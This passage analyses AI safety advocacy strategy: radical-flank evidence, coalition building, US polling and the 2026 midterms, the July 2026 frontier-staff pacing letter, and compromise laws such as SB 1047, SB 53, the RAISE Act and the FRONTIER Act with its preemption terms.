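Outside the laboratory, Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. They did not become more supportive of climate policies. The estimate was slightly negative, but that could easily be chance. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, emphasises in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% of the population. That rise is weaker evidence than the link between awareness and support, because a United Nations climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight.

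These results apply only partly to AI. Almost everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, and many people could distinguish it from Friends of the Earth. Few people could tell one AI safety group from another, so a scandal at one may damage the reputation of all of them. Simpson and colleagues warn that a movement's opponents can cause the same confusion on purpose. They also warn that their own design made a contrast more likely, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. The studies also measured sympathy and willingness to donate or protest, which are only indirect evidence of how Congress would vote.

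AI groups also have little control over who becomes their radical flank. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. Yet after a violent attack in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the man accused of it had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but people who read the news may mainly remember his connection to the group.

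Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group might gain more by openly distancing itself from the radicals. That would be harder if the group also wanted those radicals and their supporters in its coalition.

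## What a broad coalition adds to a cautious policy and what it takes away

Few legislators will vote to slow down a rich industry because one small group asks them to, so advocates of caution look for allies. They can find many, because people worry about AI's effects on their jobs, children, electricity bills and survival. These allies bring votes, but they also bring their own demands, which may do little to prevent the danger that concerns the advocates.

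### What holds a coalition together

The members of some coalitions share a goal. PauseAI's members, for example, want to stop a dangerous AI race, so if one bill fails they can back another without quarrelling.

Members of other coalitions support the same measure for different reasons. Suppose farmers and birdwatchers both oppose a new motorway, the farmers because it would cross their fields and the birdwatchers because it would cross a marsh. They can campaign together until the government moves the route off the farmland and deeper into the marsh, at which point the farmers drop their opposition. Such a coalition can be large and honest, but an opponent can split it by changing the plan.

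A coalition can also form around a word that its members understand differently. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls this a conflationary alliance in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Between 2008 and 2018, he asked dozens of people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". From roughly thirty conversations, he remembers 17 different answers, including introspection, alertness and the sense of balance. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised. Yet almost all of them agreed that consciousness was valuable, because each used the word for something they valued.

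Critch argues that such an alliance grows because its members use the same word to mean different things. The more meanings a word has, the more people can agree with a sentence that contains it. If someone insists on a definition, the members may discover that they want different things, so alliances last longer when nobody does. His interviews are weak evidence because he took few notes and reported the results from memory, which some readers criticised. But the idea doesn't depend on the exact number of meanings.

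Critch mentions "safety" as another word that may work this way, though he declines to argue the point. To a parent, AI safety may mean that a chatbot doesn't encourage a child to harm herself. To a banker it may mean protecting data from theft, and to a researcher it may mean keeping AI under human control. Suppose 60 of 100 senators promise to support AI safety, and 25 of them mean preventing an AI takeover, 20 mean protecting children and 15 mean protecting jobs. The promise may help all 60 win elections. But a bill has to define its terms, and one that deals only with takeover starts with 25 votes.

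### Who might join

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) describes a feud between two groups that both want regulation. One group fears human extinction, and the other criticises harms that AI already does, such as surveillance and miserable working conditions for the people who prepare its training data. These critics suspect that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, perhaps on purpose, while many in the first group think those harms trivial by comparison. Politics makes the feud worse, because the critics' causes are mostly those of the left and many people in the other camp are closer to libertarians or national-security hawks.

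Many other potential allies have a narrower concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who can already picture self-driving trucks on his interstate day and night. People who oppose data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, worry about the environment and local resources. Security hawks want the United States to stay ahead of China. Employees of AI companies know the most about frontier models, but their income depends on sales of those models.

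These groups can easily disagree. A hawk wants data centres on American soil, while the people who live next to the site may want them anywhere else. A truckers' union might try to keep even quite simple AI out of lorries, but someone who fears extinction may not mind self-driving lorries as long as nobody builds a superintelligence.

The table below shows each group's documented positions on five measures. A question mark means that no position is documented, so an advocate should ask the group before counting on its support.

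| Group | Pause | Pacing | Disclosure and audits | Liability for harm | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People worried about extinction | divided | many in favour | in favour | broadly in favour | some in favour |
| Critics of present harms | ? | ? | in favour | broadly in favour | ? |
| Campaigners on jobs, child safety or data centres | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Religious and populist conservatives | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
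| Security hawks | ? | ? | ? | ? | in favour |
| Staff who signed the July 2026 letter | not requested | want the tools for it | ? | ? | ? |
| Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI | Amodei against | in favour | in favour | ? | Amodei in favour |

The entries on liability come from Arnold and Toner, as do the first two groups' entries on disclosure and audits. The agreement on audits is better documented than the agreement on disclosure, which Arnold and Toner mostly infer from the two groups' interests. The export control entries for hawks and for people worried about extinction rest on a passing remark by Anton Leicht, who calls the controls hawkish and says safety advocates have added them to their platform.

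Agreement is widest on disclosure and audits, which would slow development very little. Even people who fear extinction disagree about a pause. The campaigners who could bring the most voters have no documented position on any of the five measures, because they usually campaign for other things, such as a law on children's use of chatbots or a moratorium on data centres.

### The case for a big tent

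Arnold and Toner argue that the feud mainly helps technology companies' lobbyists. By August 2024, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, but most had stalled. Lobbyists dismissed both camps together, and one investor's manifesto listed existential risk, technology ethics and social responsibility as "The Enemy".

They therefore look for measures that each camp can support for its own reasons:

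- better pay, faster hiring and more money for the officials who oversee AI;
- research into measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are;
- independent audits, perhaps with a public body to supervise the auditors, as in American accounting;
- a public system for recording AI incidents, with powers to investigate;
- a duty to disclose training data, test results and risk management for high-stakes systems;
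- clear rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm.

The government could require an outside auditor to certify certain AI systems before any agency buys them. The auditor might check a model both for bias against job applicants and for skill at hacking. People who worry more about bias and people who worry more about hacking could then support the same rule without agreeing on which problem matters more.

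This coalition agrees on specific measures, so it doesn't need a vague word to hold it together. Its weakness is that the measures are modest. Arnold and Toner admit that the measures are not a complete programme. They would give a regulator better information and more staff, but none would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

The other main argument for a broad coalition is that it would have more power. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Transformer reports that a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, claimed to have raised $140 million. A movement that small can't outspend its opponents, so it needs people who can pressure companies as customers, workers, investors and voters.

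Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that whoever turns up in organised numbers will shape the law. If people who fear extinction stay away, their concerns will be left out. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every group the pollsters looked at. Advocates who wait for voters to share their ranking of the dangers may therefore wait a long time.

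McCoy also argues that everyone in the coalition is fighting the same disease, a small set of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account, and that job losses, surveillance and harm to children are its symptoms. This may be the coalition's best slogan, but it conflates different concerns. If Congress turned the AI companies into public utilities run by elected boards, many opponents of billionaires would be satisfied. But someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligence would be about as frightened as before, because an elected board wouldn't know either.

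### What allies can cost

Leicht told Transformer that a populist movement that tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping its intended focus on existential risks. Popular demands, such as a halt to data centres, are also not necessarily good policy.

The example from the comparison of two asks can be extended to show when drift matters. There, a reporting law was worth 10 to the advocate and had a 40% chance of passing, so its expected value was 4. Suppose new allies raise the chance to 60%. If they only add a chapter on children and chatbots, the law is still worth 10 and its expected value rises to 6. But if they win the extra votes by dropping the duty to report accidents inside the companies, and the law is then worth only 6, its expected value falls to 3.6. At a 60% chance of passing, the advocate still comes out ahead if the law loses less than a third of its value.

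Drift could be much worse for the halt, which was worth 100 and had a 3% chance of passing. Suppose the allies turn it into a moratorium on new data centres, which has a 15% chance of passing but is worth only 15 to the advocate. The expected value falls from 3 to 2.25, even though the chance of passing is five times as high. The moratorium could well be worth that little, because companies could keep training models in their existing data centres and build new ones abroad.

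Leicht also objects that coalitions can hurt the movement's reputation. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, he warns against "poisoned wins", small victories that damage the movement later. His examples include joining established businesses against AI's effects on the labour market, or joining environmentalists against data centres. If an unpopular law then drives a few start-ups out of a state, opponents will blame the safety movement, even if others wrote the clause responsible. He would rather save political capital for the fights that matter most, and might even want the movement to distance itself publicly from laws wrongly associated with it.

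Joining a broad coalition also gives an organisation less control over its message. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its work with the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. An organisation can't dismiss an ally as it can an employee, and the research on radical flanks gives moderates little reason to expect help from a partner with extreme tactics.

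Leicht wrote his essay when the Democrats were out of power and unpopular, and part of his advice depends on that. He feared that Republicans would punish AI safety for its ties to the Democrats, and that those ties were still too weak for Democrats to enact it. The Democrats won Congress in November 2026, which makes seeming close to them less risky, though Donald Trump remains president. Leicht's complaint about drift doesn't depend on who is in power.

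Some advocates reject a broad coalition because they think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the danger. In their view, most people who hear "superintelligence" imagine a better chatbot, not a system that could outmanoeuvre every human institution. They argue that only drastic policies would help enough, such as an international pause or a limit on how many AI chips a private person may own. Legislators will pass such policies, and defend them afterwards, only if they roughly understand the danger, so these advocates think talking about deepfakes wastes legislators' limited attention. They would be more open to a broad coalition if a sufficient policy already existed and lacked only the votes.

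This argument is convincing for measures that need constant judgement. If an agency has to decide each month whether a model is too dangerous, allies who joined for the sake of jobs may not care if it starts approving everything. The argument is less convincing for a duty to report accidents, which works the same way whatever its supporters believed when they voted for it.

People can also learn about the larger danger from present harms. If a company can't make its hiring model treat women fairly, even though it wants to and the law requires it, then the company doesn't fully control the model. A critic of discrimination already understands this and can go on to ask what happens when the model is more capable. This only works for harms that the company wants to prevent. A data centre that uses too much water doesn't show a lack of control, because the company put it there deliberately.

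### What Americans tell pollsters

A coalition for caution would start with public opinion on its side. The best-known figure comes from a Gallup survey taken before the events of 2026, which Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In that survey, 80% of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The majority included 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

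Gallup didn't ask the 80% which rules they had in mind, so they may be a weaker coalition than their number suggests. A person worried about identity theft and a person worried about extinction would both have chosen that answer. Respondents were more specific about testing, with 72% wanting independent experts to test AI systems before release and 48% wanting the government to do it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that trust in AI was still low and that optimism about its effects on jobs and the economy had fallen.

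Polls from 2026 point the same way. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026). YouGov found in July that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figure at 64% (Labow, 2026). These last two polls don't show that the attack on Hugging Face changed many minds, although they come from different pollsters and used different wording.

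Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a mid-September YouGov poll of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough that it can give some of it up. A politician could therefore cite the poll either for or against pacing.

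In a Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of respondents wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until people could assess its safety, and 47% wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, according to Elbalad News' *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report. Another 14% preferred the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up. Supporters of a pause are a minority alone, but together with those who want a slowdown they make up 77%. This is a strong argument for a proposal that both groups can accept.

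Polls differ on which age group is most worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), concern rises from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 or older. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions differed, but a campaign that chose its audience based on one poll could easily target the wrong age group.

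Party differences are fairly small on most questions. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Republicans cared more about competing with China and Democrats cared more about the environment, but most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. So the disagreements that might split a coalition in Congress also exist among voters.

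### What voters did in November 2026

People can express support in a poll without giving anything up. A politician also wants to know whether anyone will vote for or against her because of AI, and the evidence from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 was mixed.

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress, and reports that the industry's well-funded political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

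Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor. The two findings are probably compatible. A voter may count data centres among five or six major factors and still name the cost of living when a pollster asks what drove her decision. She may vote against a candidate who welcomes a data centre to her town, but she is unlikely to change parties over the testing of frontier models.

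The ballot measures also varied more than the score of 40 to 1 suggests. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Some measures banned data centres, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, but readers can check these facts. The paper also notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. If a company can move its computers to another country, a local ban protects the town without slowing frontier AI development much.

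In June, the AI Policy Institute tested something close to whether data-centre campaigners would accept rules on frontier models instead. It asked likely voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and letting companies build them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. Only 38% chose it when the alternative was to require safety standards. About a third of the ban's support therefore seems to depend on the alternative. An advocate of safety standards might win over these voters, but the other two-thirds of the ban's supporters would still want a ban even if the standards were adopted.

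Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, offers another explanation for the anger. The voters he heard felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and they weren't furious about any particular thing that AI did. If he is right, many of them might support pacing if someone explained it to them, but they might just as easily be satisfied by a politician who denounced technology companies and did nothing else.

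All this supports Leicht's view that AI safety polls well but isn't a priority for voters, at least when "safety" means the danger from frontier models. He adds that a measure on such an issue can still pass quietly, with votes from both parties, if it is cheap. If it is expensive, one party has a reason to fight it publicly. A coalition that wants an expensive measure therefore has to make voters care about the issue first.

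### A letter that many people could sign

The July 2026 letter about pacing shows how careful wording can build a coalition. Its 1,134 signatories on the first day all worked for frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Almost a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously, according to a copy of that day's list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

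The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society "may need the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

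The signatories are asking for option value: they want the government to build a way to slow AI development, and they leave the decision to use it for later. This lets people sign whether they think AI development should slow down at once or probably never should.

The letter leaves a great deal open:

- whether the danger includes extinction;
- what would have to happen before anyone used the tools, and who would decide;
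- how much slower development should then become, and for how long;
- whether companies would have to obey;
- whether China must take part from the beginning.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires the letter's compromises. He would have said more about extinction himself, but he thinks the letter says about as much as it could without losing signatures. In his view, the drafters widened its appeal by asking for preparation instead of action, writing "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause" or "shutdown", and not spelling out the worst danger.

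The signatories' personal comments on the letter's website show how widely their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI says people must slow a "deadly race" in order to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thinks it may do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new powers won't become sprawling. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

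The signatories agreed on a fairly definite measure, and many of them published their disagreements next to it. Their coalition is therefore mostly not a conflationary alliance, which in Critch's account depends on people not noticing that they disagree. It will come under strain when someone has to decide whether to use the tools, and Gao and Sawyer might well be on opposite sides of that decision.

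The confusion began among the letter's readers. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, correctly reported that the letter did not call for a stop or an immediate slowdown. But CNN headlined its report *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) went further and said the signatories wanted companies to slow down until people could be sure of controlling the models. Advocates of a pause may welcome this exaggeration because it makes a pause look more popular among experts, but it could backfire if a senator repeats it at a hearing and a signatory corrects her.

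OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two non-profit groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. A company's approval makes it easier for employees to sign under their own names. It also suggests that the request would require little of the company. The government could satisfy the letter's wording by funding a five-year research programme, and no company would have to train its models more slowly during that time.

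Even so, the tools would be useful to people who want much more than the letter asks for. Nobody can enforce a pause without a way to check who is training what. If engineers develop such a check for a coalition of people who are cautious or just curious, advocates of a pause can use it too.

### The reaction to pacing

In September, Amodei's first essay turned the request for tools into a plan, and people in the industry began to take sides. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. OpenAI had already said it would support international methods for deciding when AI development should slow down or stop.

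By "pacing", Altman meant that progress would remain rapid but be slower than it could be, because safety work and monitoring take time and money. He thought this tradeoff was well worth it. By his definition, a company is pacing whenever it spends enough on safety to lose some speed. The AI Futures Project would have the government set limits that a company must obey even if it thinks its models are safe. If both sides keep calling their plans "pacing", the word may become as broad as "safety", and both could announce that they support pacing while disagreeing about nearly every rule.

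Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the letter in July, as had several other senior people at the company. Their signatures expressed their own views and did not commit Meta to anything. A company can refuse a limit that its employees want, so the letter does not show support from the whole industry.

Trump based his refusal to slow AI development on competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. That may worry him less than it seems, since only about half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, and few voters of either party choose a candidate for that reason. ABC News notes that Amodei acknowledged China's cooperation would be hard to get. One likely reason is that his plan has democracies coordinate before they approach China and limits the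 chips China can buy. The chip limits make pacing more acceptable to American hawks but less acceptable to the Chinese government, whose cooperation a long slowdown would need.

The signatories of the July letter had asked the US government for help, so President Trump's objection left their coalition without its most important member. Congress could still fund the tools through the budget. A Democratic majority may be willing to try, but it would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

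## What compromises have achieved and what they gave up

An advocate compromises when he gives something up to get a law, for instance by agreeing that states may no longer write their own AI rules. He then has to judge whether the law is worth what he gave up. If he asks for a reporting law when he would prefer a halt, he has only asked for less, and he can ask for the rest next year.

### Four tests for a deal

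Four questions help him judge it:

1. Is the deal better than the likely result without one? He should compare it with what would probably happen otherwise, not with his ideal law or with a country that has no rules. If three states already require reports, a federal reporting law adds less than it seems to.
2. Can legislators strengthen it later? An agency can raise a standard in months if the law lets it, while a new statute may take years.
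3. What does it close off? A deal may cancel existing laws, forbid future ones or use up the goodwill of allies.
4. Will anyone enforce it? A duty achieves little if nobody checks whether companies comply, or if the fine is too small to matter.

A deal can do badly on one test and still be worth making. For example, a weak law that leaves all later options open gives up little, even if it doesn't achieve much.

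### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's legislature passed a demanding frontier AI bill and then a more modest one, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | models above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
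| Safety plan | write, follow and publish one | write, follow and publish one |
| Release | forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | no limit, but the company must publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown | the company must be able to shut the model down | no duty |
| Outside audit | every year from 2026 | no duty |
| Accidents | report within 72 hours | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
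| Use inside the company | safeguards before training starts | regular summaries of risk assessments for the state |
| Whistleblowers | protection | protection, and an anonymous channel at large companies |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Both bills make companies write down how they will handle serious dangers. Only SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing models that were too dangerous and required outside audits. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to its main duties.

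Wiener had already weakened SB 1047 to win support. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and he changed the standard for companies from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

### What the veto taught

Some advocates conclude from the veto of SB 1047 that moderating their demands doesn't help. The bill would not have paused AI development, yet its opponents fought it as if it would. If companies resist a light rule as hard as a strict one, advocates who soften their demands give up part of what they wanted without gaining votes.

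Other advocates see the veto as a step towards a law. Newsom asked experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended disclosure, accident reports and whistleblower protections. Wiener put much of this into SB 53. Leicht recalls in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the opponents of regulation ultimately "shrugged and accepted" that bill.

The sequence of events favours the second view, but only for the part of SB 1047 that survived. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so that objection can't explain why he signed it. He probably signed it because Wiener had removed the limit on release, the audits and the shutdown duty, which companies had strong reasons to fight. SB 1047 may have helped by making SB 53 look mild, but nobody can check whether SB 53 would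 have passed without it.

SB 53 does fairly well on the first three tests. The likely alternative was no law, since Congress had passed nothing on frontier models. The law rules out very few later measures, because it overrides only city and county rules, and California's legislature can add audits whenever it has the votes. By the definition above, Wiener mostly asked for less.

Enforcement is the weak point. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 that is separate from its voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, file one document for the law and keep another "for real". This is legal, and Anthropic has to follow the document it files, but a company that writes its own obligations can make them easy to meet.

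### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the version it passed would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which removed the limit on release. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires safety plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an accident, compared with California's 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies.

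By the summer of 2026 Illinois had a similar law, SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the California, New York and Illinois measures as transparency bills that Anthropic backed. None of the three lets the state stop a dangerous model, so neither New York nor Illinois has adopted the limit on release that Wiener gave up.

Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that two political funds, one for AI safety and one for the industry, spent "absurd sums" for and against him in the Democratic primary. He lost to the man who had been the favourite from the start, so his defeat is little evidence of whether voters punish the author of an AI law. But according to Leicht, such spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI altogether.

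### Preemption and the vote of July 2025

Congress can preempt state laws by setting a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required accident reports within 15 days, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour rule, while a floor would leave it in force.

There are good reasons for a single national rule. A company trains one model for the whole country, so a state with 2% of the population can in effect set the rules for the other 98%. Filling out fifty different report forms also takes time away from the safety work they are supposed to describe. But in May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to ban state AI rules for ten years without setting national rules to replace them.

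On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions, child safety groups, Republican governors and people who fear human extinction from AI all opposed the ban, but they had different laws to defend. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, for instance, wanted to keep her state's protection for singers whose voices AI can imitate. The alliance was easy to form because the ban, in Leicht's words, "preempts everyone's favorite idea".

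The count exaggerates how many senators dislike preemption, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once he had lost. Supporters later tried and failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected. The order puts pressure on states, but only Congress or a court can cancel their laws.

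### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. This time the industry would have to accept obligations in return for preemption. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that had trained a frontier model would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast reports that the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. A company that broke the rules could owe $1 million per violation per day. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, would get a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years.

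In return, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models but could still regulate how people use them. Both the federal duties and the preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would have cancelled more than the three frontier laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office named two other California statutes it would have affected. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would have cancelled in part, concerns watermarks in AI-generated content.

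*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the supporters of the draft act. Opponents of the draft included consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

### Leicht's case for dealing

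Anton Leicht had recommended this kind of exchange before the draft was written. He thinks that people who fear a catastrophe and people who want fast progress will both soon lose influence. As AI affects more lives, voters will care mainly about jobs and children, and politicians will write laws about those. Groups that joined the safety movement to defeat the 2025 ban will have no reason to spend their influence on frontier rules. If a large AI bill needs one more vote, lawmakers can cut the clause on frontier models to get it without upsetting many people.

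He thinks the industry's political funds make this more likely. They can't easily block a child safety law that voters want, but they can get a clause removed if few voters have heard of it. He therefore advised safety groups to make a deal while the industry still had reason to fear them and enough power to deliver votes. The federal rules would have to go further than SB 53, by adding light testing before release or some regulation of companies as a whole. In return, federal law could preempt state laws on more than frontier safety.

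Leicht liked the June draft, though he admits in *The Flood* that it was probably never going to pass. He worries more about how it failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which he calls the premier safety advocacy group of its political network, ran ads against Trahan. The ads left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. Leicht worries that a politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the movement on other matters may learn from this that proposing a compromise is more dangerous than proposing nothing.

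### Why safety groups refused

ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued that states have been the backstop while Congress stalled. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, he calls restricting them "a generational mistake". All three frontier laws came from states, which supports his argument. Some critics also found the federal half of the compromise too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes in a subheading a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

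According to Leicht, the groups had two tactical reasons to reject an early offer. They expected the terms to improve as the public became more worried. They also owed their victory over the 2025 ban to unions and child safety groups, who would get nothing from narrow frontier rules and would lose the states as a place to win their own laws. He calls both choices reasonable but thinks too much of the movement has made the same bet.

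An example with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose the state laws are worth 6 to an advocate and the federal version is worth 10, so the deal looks like a gain of 4. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that some state would otherwise pass a much stronger law, worth 20, during the years of preemption. Keeping the states free is then worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.2, slightly more than the deal. But if there is also a 10% chance that Congress, without a deal, later cancels all state laws and offers nothing, refusal is worth only about 9.2, and the advocate should accept.

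So the groups were right to refuse if stronger state laws were likely and a bare ban was not. The July 2025 vote and the failed attempt to pass a ban through the defence bill suggest that a bare ban would be hard to pass. It is less clear that stronger state laws were likely, because both New York and California removed the limits on release from their bills before their governors signed them.

### The bill of July 2026

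After collecting comments, the sponsors split the draft into separate bills. The frontier part became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows large changes.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | companies with revenue above $500 million | companies with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
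| Outside checks | audits every six months | yearly audits, plus continuous assessment of the very largest companies |
| Power to stop a model | none | emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| State rules it would block | rules on how companies build models | new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and accident reports |
| Expiry | three years | the summary mentions none |

The new coverage rule would apply to a well-funded laboratory even if it has few customers. Most importantly, the Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. IAPP's *A View from DC* had pointed out that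 the June draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported both versions, credits researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The attack on Hugging Face probably explains less of the change, at least in the wording. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and the bill's text is dated 22 July, so the sponsors had presumably written most of it by then. This supports the groups who expected a better offer, though it doesn't show that they needed to attack Trahan to get it.

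### How the deal does on the four tests

Without a deal, companies would face three state transparency laws and whatever the White House could persuade them to do. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements. The draft would have added outside audits and much larger fines. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, instead of $1 million under SB 53. The July bill would also have added the power to stop a model, which no state has. On the first test, both versions seem better than the status quo for someone who cares mainly about catastrophe, but they were worse for a union because they offered little on jobs and took away some of the states' power.

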